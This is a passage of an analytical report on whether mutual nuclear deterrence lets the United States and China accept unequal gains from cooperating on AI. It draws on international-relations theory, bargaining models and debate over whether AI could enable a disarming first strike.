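# Relative and absolute gains in US–China AI competition when nuclear deterrence holds

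## What do relative gains, absolute gains and secure deterrence mean?

In international relations, absolute and relative gains are two ways of measuring what a state gets out of an agreement with another state. An absolute gain is what the state gets compared with having no agreement. A relative gain is what it gets compared with what the other state gets. Since the late 1980s, political scientists have argued over which kind of gain governments care about, at first in relation to trade and arms control. The same argument now applies to the United States and China, which could both benefit from some kinds of cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) but are also rivals with nuclear weapons.

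### Counting gains

Suppose the United States and China both start at 100, measured in billions of dollars a year or anything else that both governments value. A deal on AI would add 10 to the United States and 20 to China, leaving them at 110 and 120. Both absolute gains are positive, so a government that cares only about its own total will sign. But the deal also puts China 10 ahead, so the American relative gain is −10. An official in Washington who worries about that gap has a reason to reject a deal that would make Americans better off.

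Suppose a smaller deal is worth 3 to the United States and 1 to China. A US government that cares only about absolute gains still prefers the larger deal, because 10 is more than 3. One that cares only about the gap prefers the smaller deal, and would choose no deal over the larger one. If both governments cared only about the gap, no deal could please both, because any change that favours one hurts the other by the same amount. The serious claim is that states care about both absolute gains and the gap, and hardly anyone thinks they care only about the gap. Researchers can use formal models to calculate how much weight a state must put on the gap before it rejects a deal.

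Starting positions matter too. If the United States began at 150 and China at 100, the same 10-and-20 deal would only reduce the American lead from 50 to 40. The gap can also be measured as either a difference or a ratio, and the two can move in opposite directions. From the same starting point, a deal worth 12 to the United States and 10 to China would widen the American lead from 50 to 52, but the United States would go from having 1.5 times as much as China to about 1.47 times. Two officials could therefore disagree about which country had gained on the other.

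### Anarchy and the two schools

The usual explanation of why a government would mind a rival's larger gain starts from anarchy. Here the term means that no authority above states can enforce agreements or protect them, not that there is chaos. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) describes anarchy as an ordering principle and accepts that states under it often cooperate, though they still compete for security and war always remains possible. If another state breaks an agreement, a state can't take it to court as a company could a supplier, but it can retaliate, look for allies or put up with the breach.

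Realism is the school that gives most weight to insecurity under anarchy. Realists argue that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that wealth and technology can turn into military power. They conclude that a state has to guard its position relative to its rivals, and may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal would benefit a rival more. Realists claim only that this happens often. As Grieco, Powell and Snidal put the claim in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, fear of a partner's larger benefit "frequently" gets in the way of cooperation.

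Institutionalists accept anarchy and the selfishness of states, but they expect states to seek mostly absolute gains and to use rules and monitoring to prevent the cheating that would otherwise discourage cooperation. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, add that institutions can also ease worries about unequal shares by providing reliable information about who is gaining what and helping to even out gains over time.

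Fear of cheating and fear of a rival's larger gain are easy to confuse, but the difference matters. If inspectors could verify every clause of the 10-and-20 deal, nobody would have to worry about cheating, but China would still get 20. Joseph Grieco, a realist, challenged institutionalists' understanding of anarchy in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), and Mearsheimer credits him with showing that institutionalists had left out relative gains. Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, later conceded that he had made "a major mistake by underemphasizing distributive issues".

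That concession moved the dispute to the conditions under which relative gains matter. Keohane and Martin name two conditions, the number of major states and whether military technology favours attack or defence. With many powers of similar size, a state that falls a little behind one of them can join with others, but a contest between two, such as the United States and China, leaves less room for that. Duncan Snidal, whose models institutionalists cite on this point, allowed that relative gains can have important consequences when there are just two actors. If anything makes the United States relaxed about China's 20, or China relaxed about a deal that favours the United States, it is more likely to be military technology, above all nuclear weapons, than the number of states.

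### Secure second strike

A secure second strike is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in response to a nuclear attack, whatever the attacker does first. When both rivals have it, each is vulnerable to the other, and starting a nuclear war would be suicidal. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed how nuclear forces can survive in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

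Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay underwater for months, seawater blocks radar, and they are now so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. On land, China and Russia carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night or under cloud. The United States has no such trucks because putting nuclear weapons on highways was politically unacceptable. It relies on hardened underground silos, bombers and submarines. Governments also spread out the systems they use to order a launch. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command centres. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

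An attacker that wanted to escape retaliation could try to destroy all of the defender's nuclear weapons before they were launched, which strategists call a splendid first strike. AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes, or find missile trucks by searching satellite pictures much faster than human analysts can. But the attacker has to find everything at almost the same moment, without ever having rehearsed it. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be ruinous. The defender can counter much of this effort with decoys, netting and faster trucks, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

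An attacker could also try to cut the command links, so that surviving weapons never receive an order. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, but also the hardest to judge from outside. The attacker could not test its malware on the real network, since a test might look like the start of a war, and the defender would be using AI to patch its own systems. Even cutting the links might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to be dead.

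The remaining option is to shoot the missiles down after launch. A land-based missile from China or Russia reaches the United States in under half an hour, travelling through space at around 20 times the speed of sound. It can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. China has hundreds of missiles, also far more than American defences could handle. AI could improve tracking and help distinguish warheads from decoys, but an adversary would see a large new defence being built and have years to respond.

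### The premise

This report assumes that the United States and China both keep a secure second strike despite advanced AI, so neither can disarm the other, however far ahead it gets.

This assumption leaves room for sanctions, espionage, cyberattacks and even limited war. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that secure deterrence limits coercion, because pressing a nuclear-armed state on something it cares about enough, such as its territory or the survival of its regime, risks nuclear escalation. Their most striking example is North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic weight and still cannot make it do much that it does not want to do. The example is good evidence about matters of survival, but weaker evidence about disputes over markets or technical standards, where nobody would believe a nuclear threat.

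Specialists dispute the premise that nuclear deterrence will hold. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think it probably will, but they are much less sure it would if AI suddenly reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable tasks, and then went well past it within weeks or months. They think the main question is whether one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt its forces. A leap in the analysis of intelligence data would be particularly hard to adapt to, because the United States could make it without China noticing, whereas nobody can fill an ocean with sensors in secret. Specialists have also long disagreed about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Most academics hold that if a tenth of the Chinese arsenal got through, talk of victory would be meaningless. US policy has long treated losing two cities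 as very different from losing twenty, and on that view an AI that found most of China's weapons would matter even if it missed some. The premise may therefore be false, but it is still worth asking what would follow if it were true, because a common reason for racing to build advanced AI is the fear that the winner could dominate everyone else, and secure arsenals are the most obvious obstacle to that.

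### Where the two countries stand in AI

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them, are Chinese and some months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

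Other estimates also suggest a small gap. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, reported a somewhat earlier finding by Mozilla that the Chinese models trailed the American frontier by four months and were drastically cheaper to use. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure deserves more caution, partly because China Daily is a state newspaper and partly because a percentage on a benchmark does not convert into months. None of these estimates would capture unreleased models from laboratories in either country.

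The two industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong ones in China. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open models. This makes it harder to say who is ahead, since a country could have the best model and still lose customers worldwide to one that is nearly as good and far cheaper. It also means that the two countries are close enough for a moderately lopsided deal to change their order, which is when one would expect officials to worry most about relative gains.

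### The question and two answers

Does mutual nuclear vulnerability make it easier for the United States and China to cooperate on AI for joint gains, or do they still fear falling behind?

On the hopeful view, secure deterrence makes it easier for a state to accept a rival's larger gain. Such a gain is dangerous because the rival might turn it into military power and use it. If no amount of AI would let either China or the United States overcome the other's submarine deterrent, Washington can accept a gain of 10 even when Beijing gains 20. Keohane and Martin argue along these lines, and say that even Mearsheimer admits relative gains may not come first where secure second-strike forces are common. That reading is slightly generous, because the passage they have in mind mostly summarizes another scholar, Robert Powell, and Mearsheimer immediately objects to it.

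Mearsheimer gives the pessimistic answer, that relative gains still matter under secure deterrence. He agrees that nuclear weapons are defensive when each side can destroy the other, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had enormous numbers of them and still competed intensely, with great concern for relative gains. The same article gives two reasons to care about relative gains that are unrelated to invasion. A government may want its own firms to beat foreign ones for the sake of national prosperity, and people naturally compare themselves with others. Mearsheimer has not softened this view three decades later. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) treats great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialised states.

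Much of the disagreement depends on what governments fear. Secure nuclear arsenals remove most of the reason to worry about the other side's gains if the fear is conquest, but may remove little of it if the fear is losing industries, influence or bargaining power.

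## When will a state refuse a deal that would leave both sides better off?

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave modern realism its standard form, used an example much like the 10-and-20 deal. He imagined two states dividing a gain two to one, and warned that the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. He argued that states that feel insecure therefore ask "Who will gain more?" rather than whether both will gain. But in his account, the prospect of large gains for both sides fails to produce cooperation only as long as each state fears what the other will do with its new capabilities. Most of the later theory is about when that fear makes sense.

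### Cheating and repeated play

Institutionalists worried more about cheating, which they usually described with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay by a political scientist for students, gives typical payoffs. If both cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so both defect and lose 5 when they could have cooperated and lost 1.

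Two books from 1984, Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* and Keohane's *After Hegemony*, drew attention to what happens when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose each state cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. With the payoffs above, a state that cheats is better off by 1 today and worse off by 4 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to 4d/(1 − d), which is more than 1 once d exceeds 0.2, so even a fairly impatient state would keep its word. Keohane used this to explain what international institutions are for. States can punish cheaters themselves, so institutions don't have to, but they make it easier to see who has cheated and make a reputation for cheating more damaging.

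The argument holds only if both players survive into the later rounds. As the essay points out, if one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The argument also assumes that the terms of the deal are already set. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that a long future makes promises easier to enforce but harder to agree on, since states will hold out for better terms if they expect to live with them for decades. He suggested that this might explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the existing theory of cooperation did.

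### Grieco's formula

Grieco's objection was that a state could be certain of its partner's honesty and still refuse. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* he wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is the sensitivity coefficient, the weight the state puts on the gap between them. Grieco took k to be always above zero. He expected it to be higher against an old adversary than against an ally, higher on security than on prosperity, and higher when the partner could easily turn its gains into power.

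In the 10-and-20 deal, the United States has V = 10 and W = 20, so U = 10 − 10k. It accepts if k is below 1, refuses if k is above 1 and is indifferent if k equals 1. China has V = 20 and W = 10, so U = 20 + 10k. The more weight China puts on the gap, the more it values the deal.

When the partner gains more, the state refuses the deal once k exceeds V/(W − V), which depends only on the ratio of the two gains. A deal worth 100 to the state and 200 to its partner fails once k passes 1, while a deal worth 10 and 11 survives until k reaches 10. On this formula, then, larger benefits don't make a lopsided AI agreement more acceptable if both sides' gains grow in proportion.

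The formula also shows how two governments that both want a deal can fail to agree on one. The smaller deal from earlier is worth 3 to the United States and 1 to China. Washington prefers it to the larger deal once k passes about 0.58, although it would still take the larger deal over nothing. Beijing rejects the smaller deal once k passes 0.5. If both have a k of 0.6, both would accept the larger deal, but Washington would prefer the smaller one, which Beijing would reject. Fearon described this kind of dispute over terms.

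The student essay goes further, arguing, after the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains are relative in a dispute serious enough to lead to fighting, because the states are dividing something and one can get more only if the other gets less. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. This seems right about a border, but it fits the 10-and-20 deal less well, because that deal creates 30 that did not exist before, and the two governments have to care about the total as well as how it is divided.

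Grieco's formula also implies that a state would sometimes harm itself to harm its rival more. Suppose the United States could take a step that would lower its own payoff by 1 and China's by 5. Then U = −1 + 4k, and a government with k above 0.25 would take the step. Grieco did not intend this, since he described states as defensive, anxious to avoid falling behind but not eager to widen a lead regardless of the harm to themselves. Counting the gap only when it favours the partner would fix the problem without changing the answer to the 10-and-20 deal.

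A more serious weakness is that the formula doesn't explain what determines k. If a government turns down a profitable deal, we can always attribute the refusal to a high k afterwards. To predict a refusal, we need to know beforehand what makes k high. Grieco lists several influences and whether each raises or lowers k, but not by how much.

### Two states or many

In 1991, Duncan Snidal modeled cooperation among different numbers of states that care about relative gains. He found that with only two states, this concern makes cooperation harder even when a deal benefits both equally. With the payoffs above, a state that cheats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma saves 1 and also ends up 10 ahead of its victim. When k = 1, that lead matters enough that cooperation holds only if d is above about 0.73, compared with 0.2 before. Snidal found the effect much weaker when the situation was not a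 prisoner's dilemma before the states considered relative gains. For example, two states that both want a common technical standard have little to gain by breaking it once they have agreed.

The effect also weakens as more states join the competition, as a crude calculation shows. Suppose the United States compares its own gain with the average gain of its rivals. If China is the only rival, the 10-and-20 deal leaves the United States 10 behind. If there is a second rival, which is outside the deal and gains nothing, the average rival gains 10, the same as the United States, and k no longer affects the decision. With four rivals, the average falls to 5, so the deal puts the United States ahead, and a government that cares about its relative position has an extra reason to sign. Refusing also becomes riskier, because China can take the same offer to another state.

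All this assumes that the United States weighs each rival equally. If it gives China nine-tenths of the weight, the gap is still 8 and it refuses once k passes 1.25 instead of 1, so the other states make it only slightly more willing to accept the deal.

US–China competition in AI is close to the two-state case at the frontier, where no third country could overtake both if they held each other back. Other countries matter more elsewhere. Taiwanese factories make the most advanced chips on Dutch machines, and customers all over the world choose between American and Chinese models. A US company that declines to sell an ordinary AI service in China may lose the sale to a competitor from another country. There are few such competitors for military uses and the largest training runs, which worry security officials most. It seems safer to treat the frontier as a two-state contest and not to rely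 on the presence of other countries to ease concerns about relative gains.

### Why would a state that only wants its own gain care about the gap?

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, gave states the same aim throughout and changed their circumstances, whereas earlier writers had mostly traced the dispute between the two schools to different assumptions about what states want. The student essay compares Powell's approach to the economics of firms, which assumes that a monopolist and a shopkeeper with a hundred competitors both seek profit, even though they charge different prices.

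In Powell's model, each state cares only about its own total, so there is no k. The states first decide whether to cooperate. If they do, one may gain more than the other and become militarily stronger. It can then use force, and if it wins, it takes what the other has. Each state considers this possibility when deciding whether to cooperate. If the stronger side would lose little enough by fighting that it would attack, a relative loss now means an absolute loss later, and the weaker side refuses. If the stronger side would lose too much by fighting, it will leave its rival alone, and the weaker side can keep its own gain.

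The state appears to have a high k in the first situation and a k near zero in the second, although its preferences are the same in both. On Powell's account, the cost of fighting determines how the state behaves, and many of the differences between realism and institutionalism are special cases of one model. The threat of force also undermines the institutionalist remedy of punishing cheats in later rounds, because a state that has lost a war may be unable to punish anyone.

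### An illustration with numbers

The following illustration is a simplification made up for this section, and is much cruder than Powell's game. Two states split 100 equally. Either can attack, and the winner takes everything. An attacker that wins with probability p, and expects to lose c by fighting whether it wins or not, can expect 100p − c. It already has 50. Attack therefore pays only if

100p − 50 > c

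| Cost of war (c) | Chance of winning needed before attack pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | more than 60% |
| 30 | more than 80% |
| 45 | more than 95% |
| 50 or more | no chance is high enough |

Once c exceeds 50, no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile. Even an attacker certain to win would lose more by fighting than the 50 it has left to take.

Suppose a deal on AI would give the United States an extra 10 but raise China's chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%. If each side would lose 40 from fighting, China could expect 40 by attacking, less than the 50 it has, so it stays at peace and the United States keeps its extra 10. If each side would lose only 20, China could expect 60 and would attack. The United States would then be left with nothing on average, after its own losses from fighting, so a US government that cared only about its own total would turn the deal down.

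China could get a larger share without fighting. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the standard way to find the divisions that both sides prefer to war. The attacker's share can range from its chance of winning minus its own cost of war to that chance plus the defender's cost. If war would cost each side 20, China's share must be between 60 and 100. If Beijing demands only 60, the United States keeps 40 plus its 10 from the deal, the same total it started with. If Beijing demands more, the United States would have been better off not signing.

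This conclusion relies heavily on several assumptions, including a large jump in China's chance of winning, from 50% to 80%. If military odds simply followed economic size, the 10-and-20 deal would leave the countries at 110 and 120 and raise China's chance of winning to about 52%. A war costing more than about 2 would then be enough to deter China. People who worry about relative gains in AI usually believe that a modest lead could have a much more than proportional military effect, and the case for refusing the deal depends heavily on whether they are right.

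The limit of 50 also depends on the size of the prize. If the two states were dividing 1,000, c would have to exceed 500 to rule out attack. Someone who thinks AGI would give its owner control of most of the world's future wealth is in effect arguing that the prize is much larger.

The illustration also holds c fixed while p rises. A breakthrough that let one side destroy the other's weapons before they could be fired would raise p and lower c together, and the reassuring result would no longer hold. Secure arsenals matter to the argument because they keep c very high whatever happens to p.

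The illustration also assumes that any war would put everything at stake. Two states might instead fight for sole control of something worth 10 that they now share equally, with each losing 1 in the fighting. A state would then gain on average by attacking if its chance of winning were above 60%, however ruinous an all-out war would be, provided the small war did not escalate.

### Gains that grow

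John Matthews's main argument in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) was that relative gains matter most when they cumulate, so that an advantage today helps to produce a larger one tomorrow. A constant gap is therefore less worrying than one that widens every year. A gap of 10 that grows by a fifth each year passes 60 within ten years. If rivals instead copy half of the advantage each year, the gap shrinks to little more than 1 after three years.

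An early gain in AI could grow into a lasting advantage or soon fade. Profits from a good model pay for more computing power, and models that help researchers could speed up work on their successors, so gains can build on each other. But techniques spread. Raschka found a gap of 93 days between the leading open-weight model and its proprietary rivals, which would be a small lead if nothing else mattered. Computing power spreads less readily than published weights, so a government would probably be more willing to share test methods than the means to make chips.

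*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide territory in successive periods, where the current division sets each state's chances of winning a war in the next period. A state that concedes territory therefore loses the land and also bargains from a weaker position in the next round. A country that hands over chip technology may face the same problem if the technology helps its rival make the next generation of weapons.

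In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) traced a wide range of wasteful conflicts, including wars and revolutions, to large and rapid changes in relative power. Even if both sides know that fighting is wasteful, the side that is about to become much stronger can't bind itself to honour today's bargain once it can demand a better one, so the other side may prefer to act before that happens. If power shifts slowly, the two can adjust the bargain a little at a time. A sudden jump in AI capability is therefore more dangerous to cooperation than the same change spread over ten years, as long as force is still worth using.

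### What trading rivals have done

*Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) concluded that relative economic gains were not very important in Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War or in American trade with Japan before the Second. Britain kept its markets open while German industry overtook its own in several sectors, and the United States went on selling oil to Japan until the summer of 1941. If fear of a rival's gains often governed policy, one would expect states to have cut trade with countries they might soon have to fight.

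Liberman argued that when there are several great powers and alliances can change, a state that cuts off trade with one rival may do little for its own security. He added that a trade war can make a potential enemy more hostile, so a careful government has to weigh that hostility against whatever gains it denies the enemy. He also thought earlier studies had exaggerated the concern for relative gains by confusing economic motives with security motives. For example, a government that subsidises its aircraft industry against foreign competition may be thinking only about jobs and profits.

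The evidence does not transfer easily to US–China AI competition. Liberman's explanation depends on having many great powers, but only two are at the frontier of AI. His cases also show what governments did, not whether they were right. Britain and the United States each later fought the country they had traded with, so a realist could reply that they should have worried sooner.

The Japanese case can also be read another way. Bonfatti and O'Rourke modeled an established power that can blockade a rising one that depends on imports. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, explain how this can start a war. If the rising power expects to need more imported raw materials over time, it also expects a future blockade to hurt more, so it may prefer to fight early. Japan's attempt to become self-sufficient by conquest, and the American embargo that followed,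 fit the pattern. On this reading, relative gains mattered a good deal, but they mattered to Japan, which feared dependence. Waltz had said much the same about states in general.

### When trade makes rivals arm more

Economists have approached the question by asking how trade affects military spending. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe three ways trade can change how much two rivals arm. In their models, the rivals contest a resource such as land and bargain over it under the threat of war.

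One way trade affects how much rivals arm is by changing the prices of goods that a disputed resource helps to produce. If two countries dispute land and both export crops that need a lot of it, opening to trade raises the price of land relative to labour. The disputed land becomes more valuable, so both countries arm more, and the extra arming can cost more than they gain from trade. If they import those crops instead, land becomes cheaper, they arm less and both are better off.

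Large countries affect the prices they pay. If the United States buys something that China makes well, seizing resources from China reduces Chinese output and raises the price Americans pay. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the other's economy intact, and both arm less than they would without trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos's *Trading with the Enemy* (2017), which has the same title as Liberman's paper, shows that trade between rivals is usually worth more than the standard theory predicts, because they save on weapons as well as gaining from exchange.

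The same paper finds exceptions. If one country has far more of the contested resource per worker than the other, it may arm more when trade opens while its rival arms less, and the rival can end up worse off than with no trade at all. In the model, a difference in economic size alone does not have this effect. Both countries also arm more when they sell the same product to a friendly third country and do not trade with each other, because each can raise the price of its own exports by damaging the other's output.

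American and Chinese AI companies are closer to this last case when they compete for customers in the rest of the world. When one country sells chips to the other and buys minerals in return, the two countries are closer to the case in which trade reduces arming. Neither case fits well, because the 2017 model leaves out increasing returns, foreign investment and self-reinforcing growth. All three are prominent in AI, where training a model costs a great deal and running another copy costs little. The model also assumes that countries are competing to seize a physical resource, which describes a fight over territory better than a contest over software.

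The third effect, which is the closest to the realist argument, works through income. Trade makes both countries richer now, and each spends part of the extra income on arms in case of a later dispute. The smaller country gains proportionately more from trade and spends a larger share of its gains on arms, so the larger country loses some relative power. The larger country remains richer and stronger, but this loss can outweigh its gains from trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find this more likely when the two countries start out very unequal. The United States and China are much closer in size than such a pair would have to be, which weakens the case for applying the result to them.

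Some data support these models. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and the economist Yoto Yotov found that countries spend more on their militaries when trade with rivals is more expensive, and less when trade with friends is more expensive. This is what one would expect if trade with rivals restrains arming and trade with friends encourages it. But the pattern is across many countries, most of them without nuclear weapons, and it is weak evidence about any particular product.

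In these models, if trade adds enough to the cost of arming, a government may do better by limiting its rival's access to goods with both civilian and military uses. Garfinkel and Syropoulos give computer chips as an example, but add that such limits usually hurt the country that imposes them too, partly because companies on both sides invest and innovate less.

### Why arm if nobody will attack?

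Garfinkel and Syropoulos also find support for Powell's emphasis on the cost of war. If war is destructive enough, peace can last under any division of resources between the two countries, even when they gain relatively little from trade. If war is not very destructive, peace lasts only when one country starts with much more than the other. When they start nearly equal, each side is tempted to go to war because victory would save it years of spending on arms.

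But in their model, both countries stay at peace and keep buying weapons they never use, because the better-armed side gets a larger share in negotiations. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) focuses on this cost. In his model, states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and arms also help them get their way on disputed issues short of war. The states can agree to limit their arms and settle the issues cooperatively, but if they disarm too far, one of them will find it worthwhile to build up suddenly and attack. The more conquest is worth, the more arms both have to keep, and the more anarchy costs them even without a war.

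In Fearon's model, as in Powell's, states have more room to cooperate when conquest becomes less attractive. Fearon's model also gives states a reason to care about relative strength even if no one launches a war of conquest. How much this reason matters when c is very high depends on what happens if talks fail.

In the earlier illustration, China has an 80% chance of winning. If failed talks leave the old division in place, China cannot credibly threaten war once c, each side's cost of war, passes 30, and the United States keeps its 50. The result changes if failed talks lead to war and the two sides share equally what they save by avoiding it. China expects 80 − c from war and the United States 20 − c, so peace saves them 2c in total. Each side gets c on top of what it expects from war, which gives China 80 and the United States 20 whether c is 20 or 200.

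A dispute over technical standards or chip sales is normally of the first kind, since both sides can carry on as before if they don't reach a deal. A crisis in which ships and aircraft are already facing each other around Taiwan could be closer to the second.

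## Does mutual nuclear vulnerability make a rival's larger gain from AI harmless?

Mutual nuclear vulnerability removes most of the danger Waltz had in mind, that the state with the larger share of a gain might use it to damage or destroy the other. According to the thesis political scientists call the nuclear revolution, once each side can destroy the other's cities however the fighting goes, conquering a nuclear power makes no sense, and a great power has much less reason to measure itself against its rivals. On this view, either Washington or Beijing can let the other gain more from a deal on AI without fearing for its survival.

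### Punishment without victory

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear weapons were new because they killed quickly and changed the order of events in war, not because of how many people they could kill. He thought that by August 1945 the United States could probably have exterminated the population of Japan without them, given enough time and persistence. In the great wars of the previous hundred years, an army usually had to beat the opposing army before it could do decisive harm to the people behind it. Now a country can devastate its enemy without first winning, and can itself be devastated even if it wins.

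Relative size used to matter for survival because a larger economy paid for a larger army that shielded the population. Two nuclear powers cannot shield their populations from each other this way, whichever has the larger army. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this point in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). According to a *Book Review* in the journal CISS Insight, he linked mutual second-strike capabilities to the shrinking possibility of military victory.

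Schelling limited the argument to states with a secure second strike, meaning they could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Two gunfighters can each kill the other, but if the faster one shoots first, only the slower one dies. Similarly, a weapon that an enemy can destroy in a surprise attack may even encourage war, because each side has a reason to strike first.

### How sure would an attacker have to be?

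In the earlier illustration, two states split 100 equally, and once the cost of war, c, exceeds 50, even an attacker certain to win would be worse off for fighting. Nuclear retaliation can raise c far above 50. Suppose the attacker values its main cities at 1,000 and would lose them to retaliation. If it is certain to win and has no other losses, it gains only 50 from the war, so it benefits on average from attacking only if the chance of retaliation is below 5%.

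The attacker's chance of winning is already 100% in this calculation, so more wealth, better drones or a larger army cannot make the attack worthwhile. Only a lower chance of retaliation, less damage from it, or a bigger prize could do so. If the two states were dividing 1,000, the attacker could accept up to a 50% chance of retaliation, although a country that had lost its main cities might be unable to benefit from what it had won.

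Jervis pointed out a gap in this reasoning in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). A government can rationally start a war that it expects to leave it worse off, if it expects the alternative to be even worse. If Chinese leaders were certain that an American nuclear attack was coming and would cause them a loss of 1,000, and thought that striking first would reduce the loss to 600, they might strike first. A high c therefore rules out war for profit but not war out of fear. A rival's greater wealth alone does not create that fear, but signs that it was close to finding all of the other side's weapons might.

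### Why a disarming strike is unlikely even with AGI

James Fearon applies the idea of the nuclear revolution to AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" for anything from current models to a superintelligence far beyond human abilities, so his case does not depend on AI progress stalling. He argues that AGI could undo the nuclear revolution only if it made a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence possible, and he expects neither.

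Fearon first objects to arguments that let an imagined AGI do anything the laws of physics allow. If the worry is that it could take over a rival's nuclear command network, the rival can disconnect that network from all others. Fearon admits he has no answer if the AGI could then brainwash the people who run the network, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. Racing to build a machine with such powers would also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

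Some limits on prediction would hold for any machine. A general who privately tosses a coin to choose a route can keep an AGI from predicting the choice, at least until the order goes out. The outcome of a complicated event also depends on far more information than anyone can collect. Fearon thinks a disarming strike would fail for this reason. Thousands of uncertain steps, involving sensors, missiles and people as well as software, would have to go right on the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse the destruction of China's nuclear forces, whereas an AI system that runs a country's air traffic can learn from its mistakes.

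If a strike depends on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, all of them will work about 37% of the time. To reach 95%, which the attacker in the illustration needs, each step must work 99.995% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker can aim several warheads at one target, so the true odds could be better. They could also be worse, since one good type of decoy might fool the attacker in a hundred places at once. The attacker's main difficulty is that it cannot find out whether its true odds are better or worse than this estimate.

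The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon credits Andrew Lim, his co-author on deterrence, with the idea that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of hunters at sea. States could also hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the enemy's own country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

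Fearon expects the effects of hacking to be temporary, although it looks quicker. An attacker that disabled the command network would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Commanders could also authenticate orders with encryption and printed tables of random codes. If they use each code only once, even a very capable AI has no pattern to find.

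Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would go that far. Deterrence could hold even if Geist is wrong, because a government might still refuse to gamble on a strike that is possible but very hard to get right. Lalwani imagined an official telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would still have to decide whether to believe this, and could not check without starting a war.

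AI is more likely to improve a disarming strike's odds of success than to make one reliable. Fearon accepts that AI could reduce the expected damage from retaliation if the other side did nothing, but he expects the other side to respond and thinks a deliberate attack out of the blue is unlikely. The Cold War provides some support. Winter-Levy described research suggesting that the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. This advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible, and the United States did not attempt one. But the United States did not have an AI that improved every month, and one case of restraint is weak evidence of how leaders would behave in a severe crisis.

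Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could upset mutual assured destruction, and notes that military planners have long considered counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear weapons. If he is right, a rival's gain in AI could be extremely dangerous, but only because one side would no longer have a secure second strike.

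### Why a perfect defence is unlikely too

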